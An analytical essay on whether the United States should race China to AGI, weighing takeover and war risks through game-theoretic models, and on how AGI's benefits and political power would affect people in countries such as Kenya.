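Outsiders who worry about misuse have a fairly good reason to prefer American models to Chinese ones. American models refuse more harmful requests, and their developers publish more test results and keep more control over who uses their best systems. The reason is much weaker for outsiders who worry about an AI takeover. The United States has more alignment researchers, and critics there can speak more freely, but American companies also build the most capable models, which are the most likely to be able to take over.

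A longer American lead could still make everyone safer, whatever the merits of the United States and China, because only a country that is ahead has time to spare. The benefit depends on whether Americans decide to use some of that time to make AI safer, which they have not yet done. If the US government announced how many months of its lead it would use, for what work, and how outsiders could check, a Kenyan would have a reason to support tighter chip controls on China. For now, she would be supporting a longer lead in the hope that a president who wants to keep all of it, or his successor, will agree to use up some of it.

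## Wanting to win and choosing to race

A person can hope that America gets AGI before China and still think that America should not race for it, just as someone late for a flight can badly want to catch it without wanting the taxi driver to run red lights. Racing would probably make an American victory more likely, but it would also make a catastrophe more likely, whoever won. Whether racing is worth it depends on how much it changes each probability, and on how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one.

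### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose that if America doesn't race, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, that ruins everyone. If no catastrophe happens, America wins 60% of the time and China wins the rest. Racing raises America's share to 80%, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe to some higher figure, r. An American win scores 100 and a catastrophe scores 0. If x is the score of a Chinese win, then

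Value of not racing = 0.9 × (60 + 0.4x)

Value of racing = (1 − r) × (80 + 0.2x)

If a Chinese win scores 20, not racing is worth 61.2. Racing would be worth 84 if it carried no risk at all, so it pays until r reaches about 27%. The answer changes a lot with the score of a Chinese win:

| Score of a Chinese win | Racing pays until the risk of catastrophe reaches |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 27% |
| 70 | About 16% |
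| 100 | Racing never pays |

Someone who thought Chinese rule would be worse than extinction would accept far more risk. If they scored Chinese rule at −100, racing would be the better choice until the risk reached 70%.

Nationalists often don't belong in the first row of the table, or cosmopolitans in the last. A nationalist who counts only Americans, and expects Chinese rule to ruin their lives, might give a Chinese win 20. A cosmopolitan who counts everyone equally, and expects China to impose a permanent tyranny on the whole world, might also give it 20. Both should then race until the risk reaches 27%. Another nationalist might expect China to trade with America and otherwise leave it alone. She might give a Chinese win 70, and should then be more cautious than the cosmopolitan. Finding out what the CCP would do with AGI could therefore change a person's answer more than deciding whom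 to care about.

Whom to care about matters most when a victory would affect some countries much more than others. Suppose a Chinese win would be terrible for Americans, who would score it 20, but as good as an American win for everyone else, who would score it 100. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so the average score would be about 97. The first nationalist would still accept a risk of up to 27%, but a cosmopolitan would accept less than 11%, because everyone would bear the extra risk and only Americans would benefit.

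The example also leaves out how soon AGI arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that getting AGI's benefits earlier is a reason for speed. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent half of those deaths, getting it a year sooner would save about 30 million people, or 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, that would justify roughly 0.4 percentage points of extra extinction risk. The benefit is real but small compared with the risks in the table.

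### Why both countries might race anyway

The reasoning so far assumes that China's behavior is fixed. If China sped up in response, America might still win only 60% of the time, and both countries would have added to the risk without improving their odds of winning.

People who argue for racing usually accept this but consider it unavoidable. They describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with this version and change it in three steps. The table gives one country's payoff in each situation. The exact numbers are arbitrary, and only the ranking within each column matters.

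| | Usual argument | Adding catastrophic risks | Doubting a decisive advantage | Adding gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a country gets 4 rather than 3 by racing if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

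The first change is to add catastrophic risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: an AI takeover, the use of obedient AI to seize power, a war to stop a rival's project, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that nobody intended. Aligning the AI would directly remove only the first. Preventing some of the others requires laws or treaties, which take time to negotiate however good the AI is. Racing therefore makes a catastrophe more likely, and the payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1.

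But this change does not give either country a reason to stop. A country still gets 4 rather than 3 by racing if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. On these payoffs, the dangers of a race only make the likely result worse than people thought, though people who warn about those dangers sometimes seem to expect the warning to be enough to stop the race.

The next two changes do make a difference. If getting AGI first would not let a country dominate the others, the payoff from racing alone would fall to 3, and a country would have no reason to race against a rival that holds back. If the two could also work together on safety, and were less likely to go to war, holding back together would be worth 5. Each country would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, but it would still race if it expected the other to race, since a payoff of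 1 is better than 0.

Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive advantage, would reject the third column but could accept the second. The second column, however, may make racing look better than it is. It leaves the payoff for racing alone at 4, although a country that hurries can lose control of its AI even if nobody else is hurrying. It also assumes that each country does better when both race than when it lets the other win, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If the payoff when both race were −1, a country that was sure the other would race would do best to hold back.

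Game theorists call this situation chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. This is hardly reassuring, because each driver has a reason to convince the other that he won't swerve.

### How hostility makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might lead each side to take fewer precautions. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

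The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards each other. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. A rival's safe win is therefore as bad as a disaster when e is 1, while teams don't mind who wins safely when e is 0.

Suppose that no team knows how able it or anyone else is. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

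se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both take every precaution and there is no disaster.

In the worked example, the score of a Chinese win measures enmity, with a score of 20 corresponding to an enmity of 0.8 and a score of 70 to 0.3. So an American who persuades others that a Chinese victory would be dreadful makes them willing to accept more risk and, if the model is right, also makes the race riskier. She may be right about the CCP, but exaggerating the threat could get people killed.

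More surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows even its own ability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each team knows both. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a strong reason to hurry. American and Chinese companies know a great deal about each other, because they can test each other's public models within hours of release. They could keep more secret, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach an agreement.

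The model is very simple. It assumes a single contest in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. It also assumes that every precaution slows development, though quick safety tests would do so less than measures that take months. The results are therefore better evidence about what makes a race more or less dangerous than about how dangerous the present one is.

### If winning would bring dominance

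People who want to race usually say that winning would let a country dominate its rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that this is true and that governments understand what is at stake. They then argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

The first danger is war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, Beijing would have good reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no need to race. America might hide its progress, but a project that needed so much electricity and so many chips and staff would be hard to hide. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be close, and America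 would have no spare time for safety. America will also struggle to keep its lead if Chinese spies can steal the models, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack. Governments might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very fast.

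The second danger is losing control. To dominate a rival that was only months behind, a country would need its AI to improve extremely quickly. Methods that had controlled weaker systems might then stop working, and nobody would have time to find new ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

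The third danger is that the few Americans who controlled a superintelligence could dominate other Americans too. A hurried and secret project would give voters and Congress little chance to stop them.

This argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right that AGI could not overcome a nuclear deterrent, China would have much less reason to attack. But America would also gain much less by winning, so it would make little sense to accept a large risk of catastrophe to have better software for a few months.

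Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might build a superintelligence that it knew could kill everyone. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance that they would lose control of it. They also think that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which they regard as no better than extinction. They will build it because 10% is the smaller risk.

Someone in Kenya has reason to disagree. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, American restraint would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%. She might prefer American domination to Chinese domination but still think the difference was not worth an extra 8% chance of everyone dying. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether the first atomic explosion might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it would be better to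 accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, goes further in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes, unlike an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. In the worked example, this would put r close to 100%, and the score of a Chinese win would hardly matter.

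Tegmark wants governments to encourage "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Under his proposal, companies could not sell AGI until they had shown quantitatively that it was safe, as makers of jet engines must. He expects America and China each to adopt such rules for its own protection, without a treaty at first, because both already regulate medicines and aircraft this way.

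This would be a good plan if both governments believed him about the risk. A government that put the risk at 10% might see its rival's restraint as a chance to win. The category of tool AI has also become harder to apply since 2024, because companies now sell agents that can work for hours without supervision. An agent that someone bought as a tool for fixing software might later attack another company's computers.

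A commenter on Tegmark's essay identified the main disagreement as whether losing control of AI is a bigger danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter suspected that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it, compared with 5% to 25% for an AI catastrophe. Someone who believed those numbers, and thought racing would eliminate most of the risk of authoritarian rule, could reasonably choose to race, though Tegmark would reject the estimate for an AI catastrophe.

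### When pausing would be in both countries' interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that even selfish governments might choose a pause, which many people assume would require governments to put humanity ahead of their own countries. In their model, two countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If a country that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. They chose that number after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

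The model has four possible results, depending mainly on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be:

- **Preemption:** both countries race, because each fears the other's victory more than the added risk.
- **Trust:** each country will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the country behind it races to overtake.
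- **Safe harmony:** both countries pause.

A country will join its rival in pausing if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Here C is the harm from a catastrophe and W is the advantage of winning over losing, both relative to the value of a safe victory. The safety level of a country that races, s, is 0.85. L is the chance that the country would lose if both paused. B is the boost it would get by racing while its rival paused, and here e is the usual mathematical constant.

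In the worked example, suppose the two countries are level and fairly confident about what it takes to build a superintelligence. By these formulas, both will race if each scores the other's victory below about 61. Between 61 and 90, the result depends on trust. Above 90, each will pause whatever the other does. A score of 20 therefore leads to a race, while 70 makes a pause possible. If the countries are less certain about the technology, they can agree to pause at scores as low as 43, because neither can be confident that racing would benefit it.

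A large lead affects the two countries' willingness to pause in opposite ways. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both paused. The leader would join a pause even if it scored its rival's victory at only 4, while the country behind would join only if it scored the leader's victory at 76 or more. So a longer American lead might make Americans more willing to slow down and the Chinese government less willing, unless China had good reason to think an American victory would be tolerable. Aschenbrenner's offer not to interfere in China's affairs might therefore do more to bring about a pause than Amodei's hope of changing its government.

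Roussel and colleagues think that pausing may be closer to both countries' interests than people assume, because fear of losing control has grown. They cite expert warnings, international summits and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it was shown to be safe. But most of their evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024. Trump has since rejected a slowdown, and American polls are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear. The model also ends when one country builds a superintelligence, although the loser might later build another dangerous one. Even if both countries wanted to pause, each would need a way to check that the other had done so.

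### A calculation in favor of racing

A simulation that appeared online in 2024 gave a narrow win to racing, which surprised its author. It compared an American race against China with a world in which America stopped and left China to build powerful AI alone. A catastrophe was worth 0, and the future under an international consortium that avoided catastrophe was worth 1. These were the average inputs:

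| Who builds powerful AI first | Risk of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| America, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, after America stops | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international consortium | 2% | 1.00 |

The author gave Chinese victories fairly high values because everyday life in China did not seem so bad, extinction seemed far worse, and who won might not matter much in the long run. Racing still had a higher average value than stopping, 0.754 compared with 0.722. Americans who raced were more likely to avoid catastrophe than the Chinese were without a rival, and this outweighed the greater danger if China won the race.

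Some inputs favored stopping. America won only about 53% of the simulated races, because the two countries' dates were drawn separately, as if a technical problem could delay one for decades without affecting the other. If America kept its lead more often, racing would look better.

But nobody knows these numbers well enough to rely on a difference of 0.03, and a small change could reverse the result. If the risk in a China without a rival were 11% instead of 15%, racing and stopping would be about equal. The author's own estimate of the risk of catastrophe in an American-led race was about 55%, far above the 10% in the simulation.

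The bigger problem is that racing is compared with America giving up and letting China carry on alone, which few people want. When the author gave America a 20% chance of persuading China to join a consortium after it stopped, the average value of stopping rose to 0.774, which was better than racing. A 10% chance was not quite enough, and the averages imply that the two options would be equal at about 12%.

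One reader pointed out that China would have less reason to join a consortium if it knew America would never compete, which is a good argument against stopping first. Someone who wants an agreement might therefore want America to stay able to race and to say it will hold back if China does.

### Whether China is racing

If China is already racing, American restraint might only give it the lead. If it isn't, America would lose little by slowing down, and racing might persuade China to start. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* points out that a country can easily win if no other country is racing. In the worked example, America might then win 75% of the time without racing, instead of 60%. Even someone who scored a Chinese win at 20 should then stop racing once the risk reached about 14%.

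Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at Cambridge, is a leading critic of the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no evidence of a race to AGI in what Chinese leaders say in public, how much China invests, or how concentrated its resources are.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in a real race, governments would spend heavily on the most advanced models, keep them secret and stop researchers from moving abroad. They saw relatively little of this in 2025, and anyone can still download most of the best Chinese models. China's refusal of some American chips is further evidence against a race, since a government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have taken them.

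Critics reply that Chinese companies are racing even if their government isn't. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who has announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. The institute argues that if America alone stopped, China would gain an enormous advantage. China might also have a secret project, which would leave few traces in speeches or budgets. But Katzke and Futerman argue that America could not hide such a project, partly because of the electricity and chips it would need, and their reasons apply to China too.

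Wu's plan is good evidence that at least one large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would give up other goals to get it. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right about the government, based on what is publicly known, but some of this evidence is more than a year old. Chinese officials now write about AI that improves itself, and a government that takes superintelligence seriously might slow down or speed up. American talk of global dominance gives it a reason to speed up.

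The United States has not behaved like a country in an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Both countries therefore still have time to avoid a race.

A Lawfare article about the Chinese company DeepSeek argues that if the United States and China were nearly tied, they should race less, although Americans sometimes treat each Chinese success as a reason to go faster. Aschenbrenner could reply that a small burst of speed is most likely to decide the race when it is close. That is true, but it is also why both sides would then be most tempted to skip precautions.

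### Slowing China without hurrying America

A country can improve its chances of winning by going faster or by slowing its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count both as parts of racing, and Washington often pursues them together. In 2021, according to Transformer, the commission led by Eric Schmidt asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and much more spending on AI. But the two affect safety differently, because stopping Nvidia from selling a chip in China does not make American AI developers skip safety tests.

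Suppose that in the worked example, chip controls raised America's share of victories from 60% to 80% and left the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Someone who scored a Chinese win at 20 would value the controls at 75.6, racing with a 20% risk of catastrophe at 67.2, and doing neither at 61.2. Even someone who scored a Chinese win at 70 would prefer the controls to doing neither, by 84.6 to 79.2. Someone who did not mind which country won would see no benefit unless the controls also delayed dangerous AI.

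*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that skipping safety tests would save American developers very little. An official who wanted to protect the American lead could do far more by not selling chips to China than by dropping the tests.

Controls also have drawbacks. They encourage China to build its own chips, and they could push a government that was not racing to start racing. They may also make a conflict over Taiwan more likely, since so many of the world's advanced chips are made there. A cosmopolitan must count the harm to Chinese patients who would wait longer for better AI, and to people elsewhere who would have bought it cheaply from Chinese companies. If controls added as much to the risk of catastrophe as racing did, they would be no better than racing.

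Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests one way to judge them. When every team knows how able the others are, the leading team's safety level, up to a maximum of 1, is

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead in ability over the second team and e is the enmity between them. Controls that widened the lead by a quarter would make the leader safer if nothing else changed. If they also increased enmity by a quarter, they would bring no extra safety at all. An American government that wanted the benefit would therefore have to tighten the controls while convincing China that it did not plan to use its lead to overthrow the CCP.

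The second team may also be American, in which case keeping chips from China would not widen the leader's lead. Someone who feared both a Chinese victory and an AI takeover would want strict chip export controls and domestic safety rules. The Trump administration has instead allowed some advanced chips to go to China, while promising to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" for American developers.

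## What people outside the United States would gain, and what say they would have

If an American AGI discovered a one-dose malaria vaccine, a farmer in western Kenya might get it within a few years. She would be less likely to get a share of the AI's profits, and she would probably have no say in what the American government did with its new power. A safe American victory could therefore make her healthier but leave her with less control over her life than she has now.

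### Which gains would spread by themselves

Some gains would reach Kenya even if no American cared about Kenyans. Anyone can learn from published research on better batteries or hardier seeds, and companies export cheap goods because they want customers. Amodei's example is mobile phones, which spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities.

Other gains depend on a decision by whoever controls the AI. Profits go to a company's shareholders, and partly to the American government in tax, unless someone gives the money away. Chips are scarce, so sending more to Nairobi leaves fewer for Texas, and the American government can block the sale.

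| Gain | How it could reach Kenya | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Published research and copying | Secrecy and patents |
| Cheaper goods | Ordinary trade | Tariffs, or Kenyans losing the wages they would spend |
| Medicines | Trade, cheap copies and health campaigns | Patents, or too few clinics |
| Income from AI | Gifts, or taxes that cross borders | Owners and governments keeping the money |
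| Computing power | Sales of chips, or remote access to them | Export controls and high prices |
| Security | Promises of protection | A change of mind in Washington |

In 2024, Amodei guessed that about half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Some discoveries would be easy to distribute. A vaccine that people need only once is simpler to deliver than a drug they need each time they fall ill, and scientists might wipe out malaria by altering mosquitoes, without having to treat anyone. But he said spreading the benefits would take a huge effort by governments, companies and charities.

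He is less confident about incomes. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is for poor countries to grow by 20% a year, twice the rate of the most successful East Asian economies. He thinks this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level, around $13,000, in five to ten years. At that rate, output per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Even in this scenario, catching up with China's present level would take about ten years, the top of his range, and longer if the population kept growing.

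AI could also make some poor countries poorer. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that these countries have usually developed by selling cheap labour, either directly or in the form of manufactured goods. They expect companies to automate some of this work and move it back to their own countries. A Nairobi call-centre worker who lost her wage could then be worse off even if everything in the shops were cheaper. The farmer might do better, since she sells food. The call-centre worker would gain more from a share of the income from AI than from the faster spread of new products.

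### Promises to share the rest

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) proposes a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that fairness entitles everyone to some of the benefits if things go well, because everyone shares the risk that AI destroys humanity. Even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share that risk, and nobody could compensate her afterwards if things went badly.

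Her share is then owed to her as compensation, whereas most proposals treat it as a gift. But compensation does not make every risk acceptable. People accept small risks from other people's cars, but a man who played Russian roulette for money with a gun to a stranger's head could not excuse himself by sharing the winnings with the stranger. If the risk of extinction were anywhere near 10%, the girl could reasonably say that she would rather they didn't take it.

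Bostrom and colleagues also argue that sharing would become very cheap. If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. A single state might become so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone an excellent life. Ensuring that the state gave something would then matter more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

The United States has not given away a larger share of its income as it has grown richer. Americans are more than three times as rich as they were in 1960, but official foreign aid fell from over 0.5% of national income to about 0.2% in 2024. The amount in dollars still grew, which somewhat supports Bostrom's view that a tiny share of a huge economy could be enough.

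Amodei's plan to reward countries that support a democratic coalition would give America and its allies a selfish reason to share. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Under that programme, America helped other countries get nuclear reactors and training if they promised to use them peacefully, and dozens of countries benefited. But India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in 1974. A coalition that feared a repeat would probably keep its best models on its own computers and let other countries use them remotely. That would be safer, but it would let the coalition cut those countries off.

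It is also hard to see how the same benefit can be both a reward for allies and something everyone is owed. The girl in Azerbaijan bears the risk whichever side her president takes. Amodei himself writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI did little for poor countries. He could reconcile his two aims by sharing medicines with everyone and keeping chips and military help for supporters.

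Companies could also make promises of their own. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies commit themselves, before anyone knows which of them will succeed, to donate part of any enormous profits. The share would rise with the size of the profits compared with the world economy:

| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
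|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

At today's world output, a company would owe nothing until its profits passed $100 billion a year. In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe 1% of $2.41 trillion and 20% of $2.32 trillion, about $488 billion in total, or just under a tenth of its profits. That is roughly $50 for each of the ten billion people who may be alive then, or nearly $500 for each of the poorest billion.

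The promise is cheap for a company that probably won't win. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that signing would cost a company with a 1% chance of such profits an expected $650 million or so, about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. The likely winners are easier to name now than in 2019, so signing would cost them much more.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall than a windfall clause, but the clause could send money abroad, which taxes seldom do.

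A more serious problem is that companies can change their promises. When OpenAI took outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the company instead. A clause that courts could enforce would be harder to drop. But it would bind only the company, so a president who took control of the AI could ignore it.

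### What America offers now

The US government mostly treats AI as something to sell. The Commerce Department's export programme helps groups of American companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* says that each group must show how its package would advance American national interests in a particular market. A group's case is stronger if the buyer might otherwise choose Chinese technology. In November 2026, the department chose 33 groups. American officials will help them find customers, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

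A hospital in Nairobi might gain a lot from one of these packages, if it could pay. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the US government to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy and warn against using it to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If they are right about that danger, the programme may add little for countries that companies already ignore.

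Washington has allowed some rich buyers to import large quantities of chips while tightening controls on exports to other countries. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes an agreement to allow exports worth tens of billions of dollars. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) The same month, the department began requiring licences for exports to five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, names them as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

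Sales can still go ahead with a licence, and the purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips. The new rule also revoked a Biden administration rule that would have capped sales to most of the world, including Kenya. But Brazil is a democracy with about 70 times as many people as Qatar, which is a monarchy, so a Brazilian who had hoped that America would share its AI with fellow democracies has some reason to be disappointed. According to Just Security's *export controls* page, changes in American export policy are causing India to hedge against relying too heavily on American technology.

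### How earlier promises turned out

Effective treatment for AIDS appeared in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. Patients in rich countries soon got it. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered the drugs for $350 a year, while 39 drug companies were suing South Africa over a law that would have made cheap medicines easier to buy. The companies dropped the case that April. In January 2003, President George W. Bush said that nearly 30 million Africans had the virus and only 50,000 were getting the medicine they needed. He started PEPFAR, a programme that has since spent more than $100 billion on treating and preventing HIV. The US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives.

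PEPFAR, the American program that pays for HIV treatment abroad, is the best evidence that the United States might share the benefits of AGI with people who can offer it little in return. But PEPFAR began seven years after effective treatment became available, and millions of Africans died of AIDS in between. It was also able to treat far more people because Indian companies had already made cheaper copies of the drugs.

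COVID-19 vaccines reached poor countries sooner, though too late for many people. Vaccination began in December 2020. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters of people in rich ones. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that almost 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its population by that date. The United States exported very few doses until the middle of 2021, then gave away more than 600 million. China exported over a billion that year but sold most of them.

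American generosity can also end suddenly. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government had cancelled 83% of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency. USAID closed that July. A study in *The Lancet* projected more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued, though the real number will depend on how much other donors and poor countries' own governments do. Kenyans had no vote on the cuts. In December 2025, the United States offered Kenya $1.6 billion for health care over five years, on terms that included sharing Kenyan health data. A Kenyan court soon suspended the data sharing.

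China has mostly lent money. Researchers at Boston University count about $182 billion in Chinese loans to African governments and public bodies from 2000 to 2023. Kenya used some of the money to build a railway from Mombasa to Nairobi, and is still paying for it. Annual lending fell from over $28 billion in 2016 to less than $5 billion in 2023. The Lowy Institute estimated that developing countries owed China $35 billion in repayments in 2025. At its best, America has been more generous than China, because most of its aid never had to be repaid, but neither country has been dependable.

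People outside the United States should care about whether a benefit can be taken back. Once Kenya knew how to make a medicine, it could keep making it even if relations with the country that invented it soured, whereas a yearly payment or remote access to an American data centre could stop after one election. If Americans want to make a lasting promise to share AI's benefits, they could start by publishing how to make medicines and letting other countries produce them.

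### Whether a kind hegemon would wrong anyone

Many people would feel uneasy if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, even if it shared medicines and income with everyone and never threatened anybody. The philosopher Philip Pettit has tried to explain why.

Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) says that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. His usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never beat him, but the slave has to watch the master's moods and stay on good terms with him. Kenya's government might similarly avoid criticising Washington, or vote with it at the United Nations, without receiving any threat.

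In Pettit's sense, interference is not arbitrary if the people who face it control it. Suppose a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only on a day's notice. If she refuses him a drink that evening, she interferes with him on terms he set. American power over Kenyans would not be domination if Kenyans could control how America used it, but American courts and elections do not give them that control.

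Matthew Kramer, another philosopher, thinks that people lose freedom only to the extent that interference is likely. He imagines a giant who lives near a village and could easily rule it, but wants only to be left alone in the hills. Kramer sees no reason to call the villagers unfree. Pettit would reply that they are free only because the giant happens to like solitude. Kramer's view is attractive if the giant will never change, but the United States gets a new president every four or eight years, and the next one may not want to leave other countries alone.

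Pettit's definition also implies that America already dominates Kenya to some degree, since it could bomb or blockade the country tomorrow. At present, Kenya can turn to China or Europe for help, and an American president would have to justify an attack or blockade to voters. A decisive advantage from AGI could remove both protections, which could make the existing domination much harder to escape.

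A kind American hegemon would not wrong anyone just by having overwhelming power if American companies had stumbled into it. America would be more blameworthy if it had sought that power deliberately, or if it kept power it could safely give up. A supporter could argue that America needed the power to stop anyone from building an AI that might kill everybody. That could justify inspecting data centres everywhere, but not controlling Kenya's taxes or elections. A hegemon that wanted to avoid dominating other countries would let them check that it used its power only for inspections.

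### Who should have a say

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because somebody must first decide who votes on that question. Many advocates of democracy have answered that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that this principle has to cover everyone a decision might affect, which could mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Suppose Congress votes on whether to give a tenth of AGI's profits to poor countries. Kenyans would obviously be affected if the measure passed, and it would be odd to say they had no stake in the vote just because Congress rejected it and they got nothing.

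Letting the whole world vote sounds less absurd for superintelligence, which could kill or enrich people in every country, than for a school budget in Ohio. Goodin knows that a world electorate is a long way off, and considers other ways to protect outsiders, such as limiting what a country may do to them or making it compensate them for harm.

Arash Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) starts from the narrower idea that a government owes a say to the people it coerces, and applies it to immigration. Border guards use force and threats against foreigners as well as citizens, so he thinks foreigners are entitled to help make the rules. David Miller replies that preventing people from doing something is different from coercing them. A guard who keeps a traveller out of one country leaves her free to do many other things, whereas a robber with a gun forces her to do what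 he wants.

By Miller's distinction, the United States would be closing off one option if it refused to sell chips to Kenya, but it would be coercing Kenyans if it threatened to bomb a data centre there. On Abizadeh's principle, that coercion would entitle them to a say. The new American chip rule lies somewhere between these cases. A data centre in Malaysia can avoid the rule by not buying American chips, but nobody else sells enough good ones.

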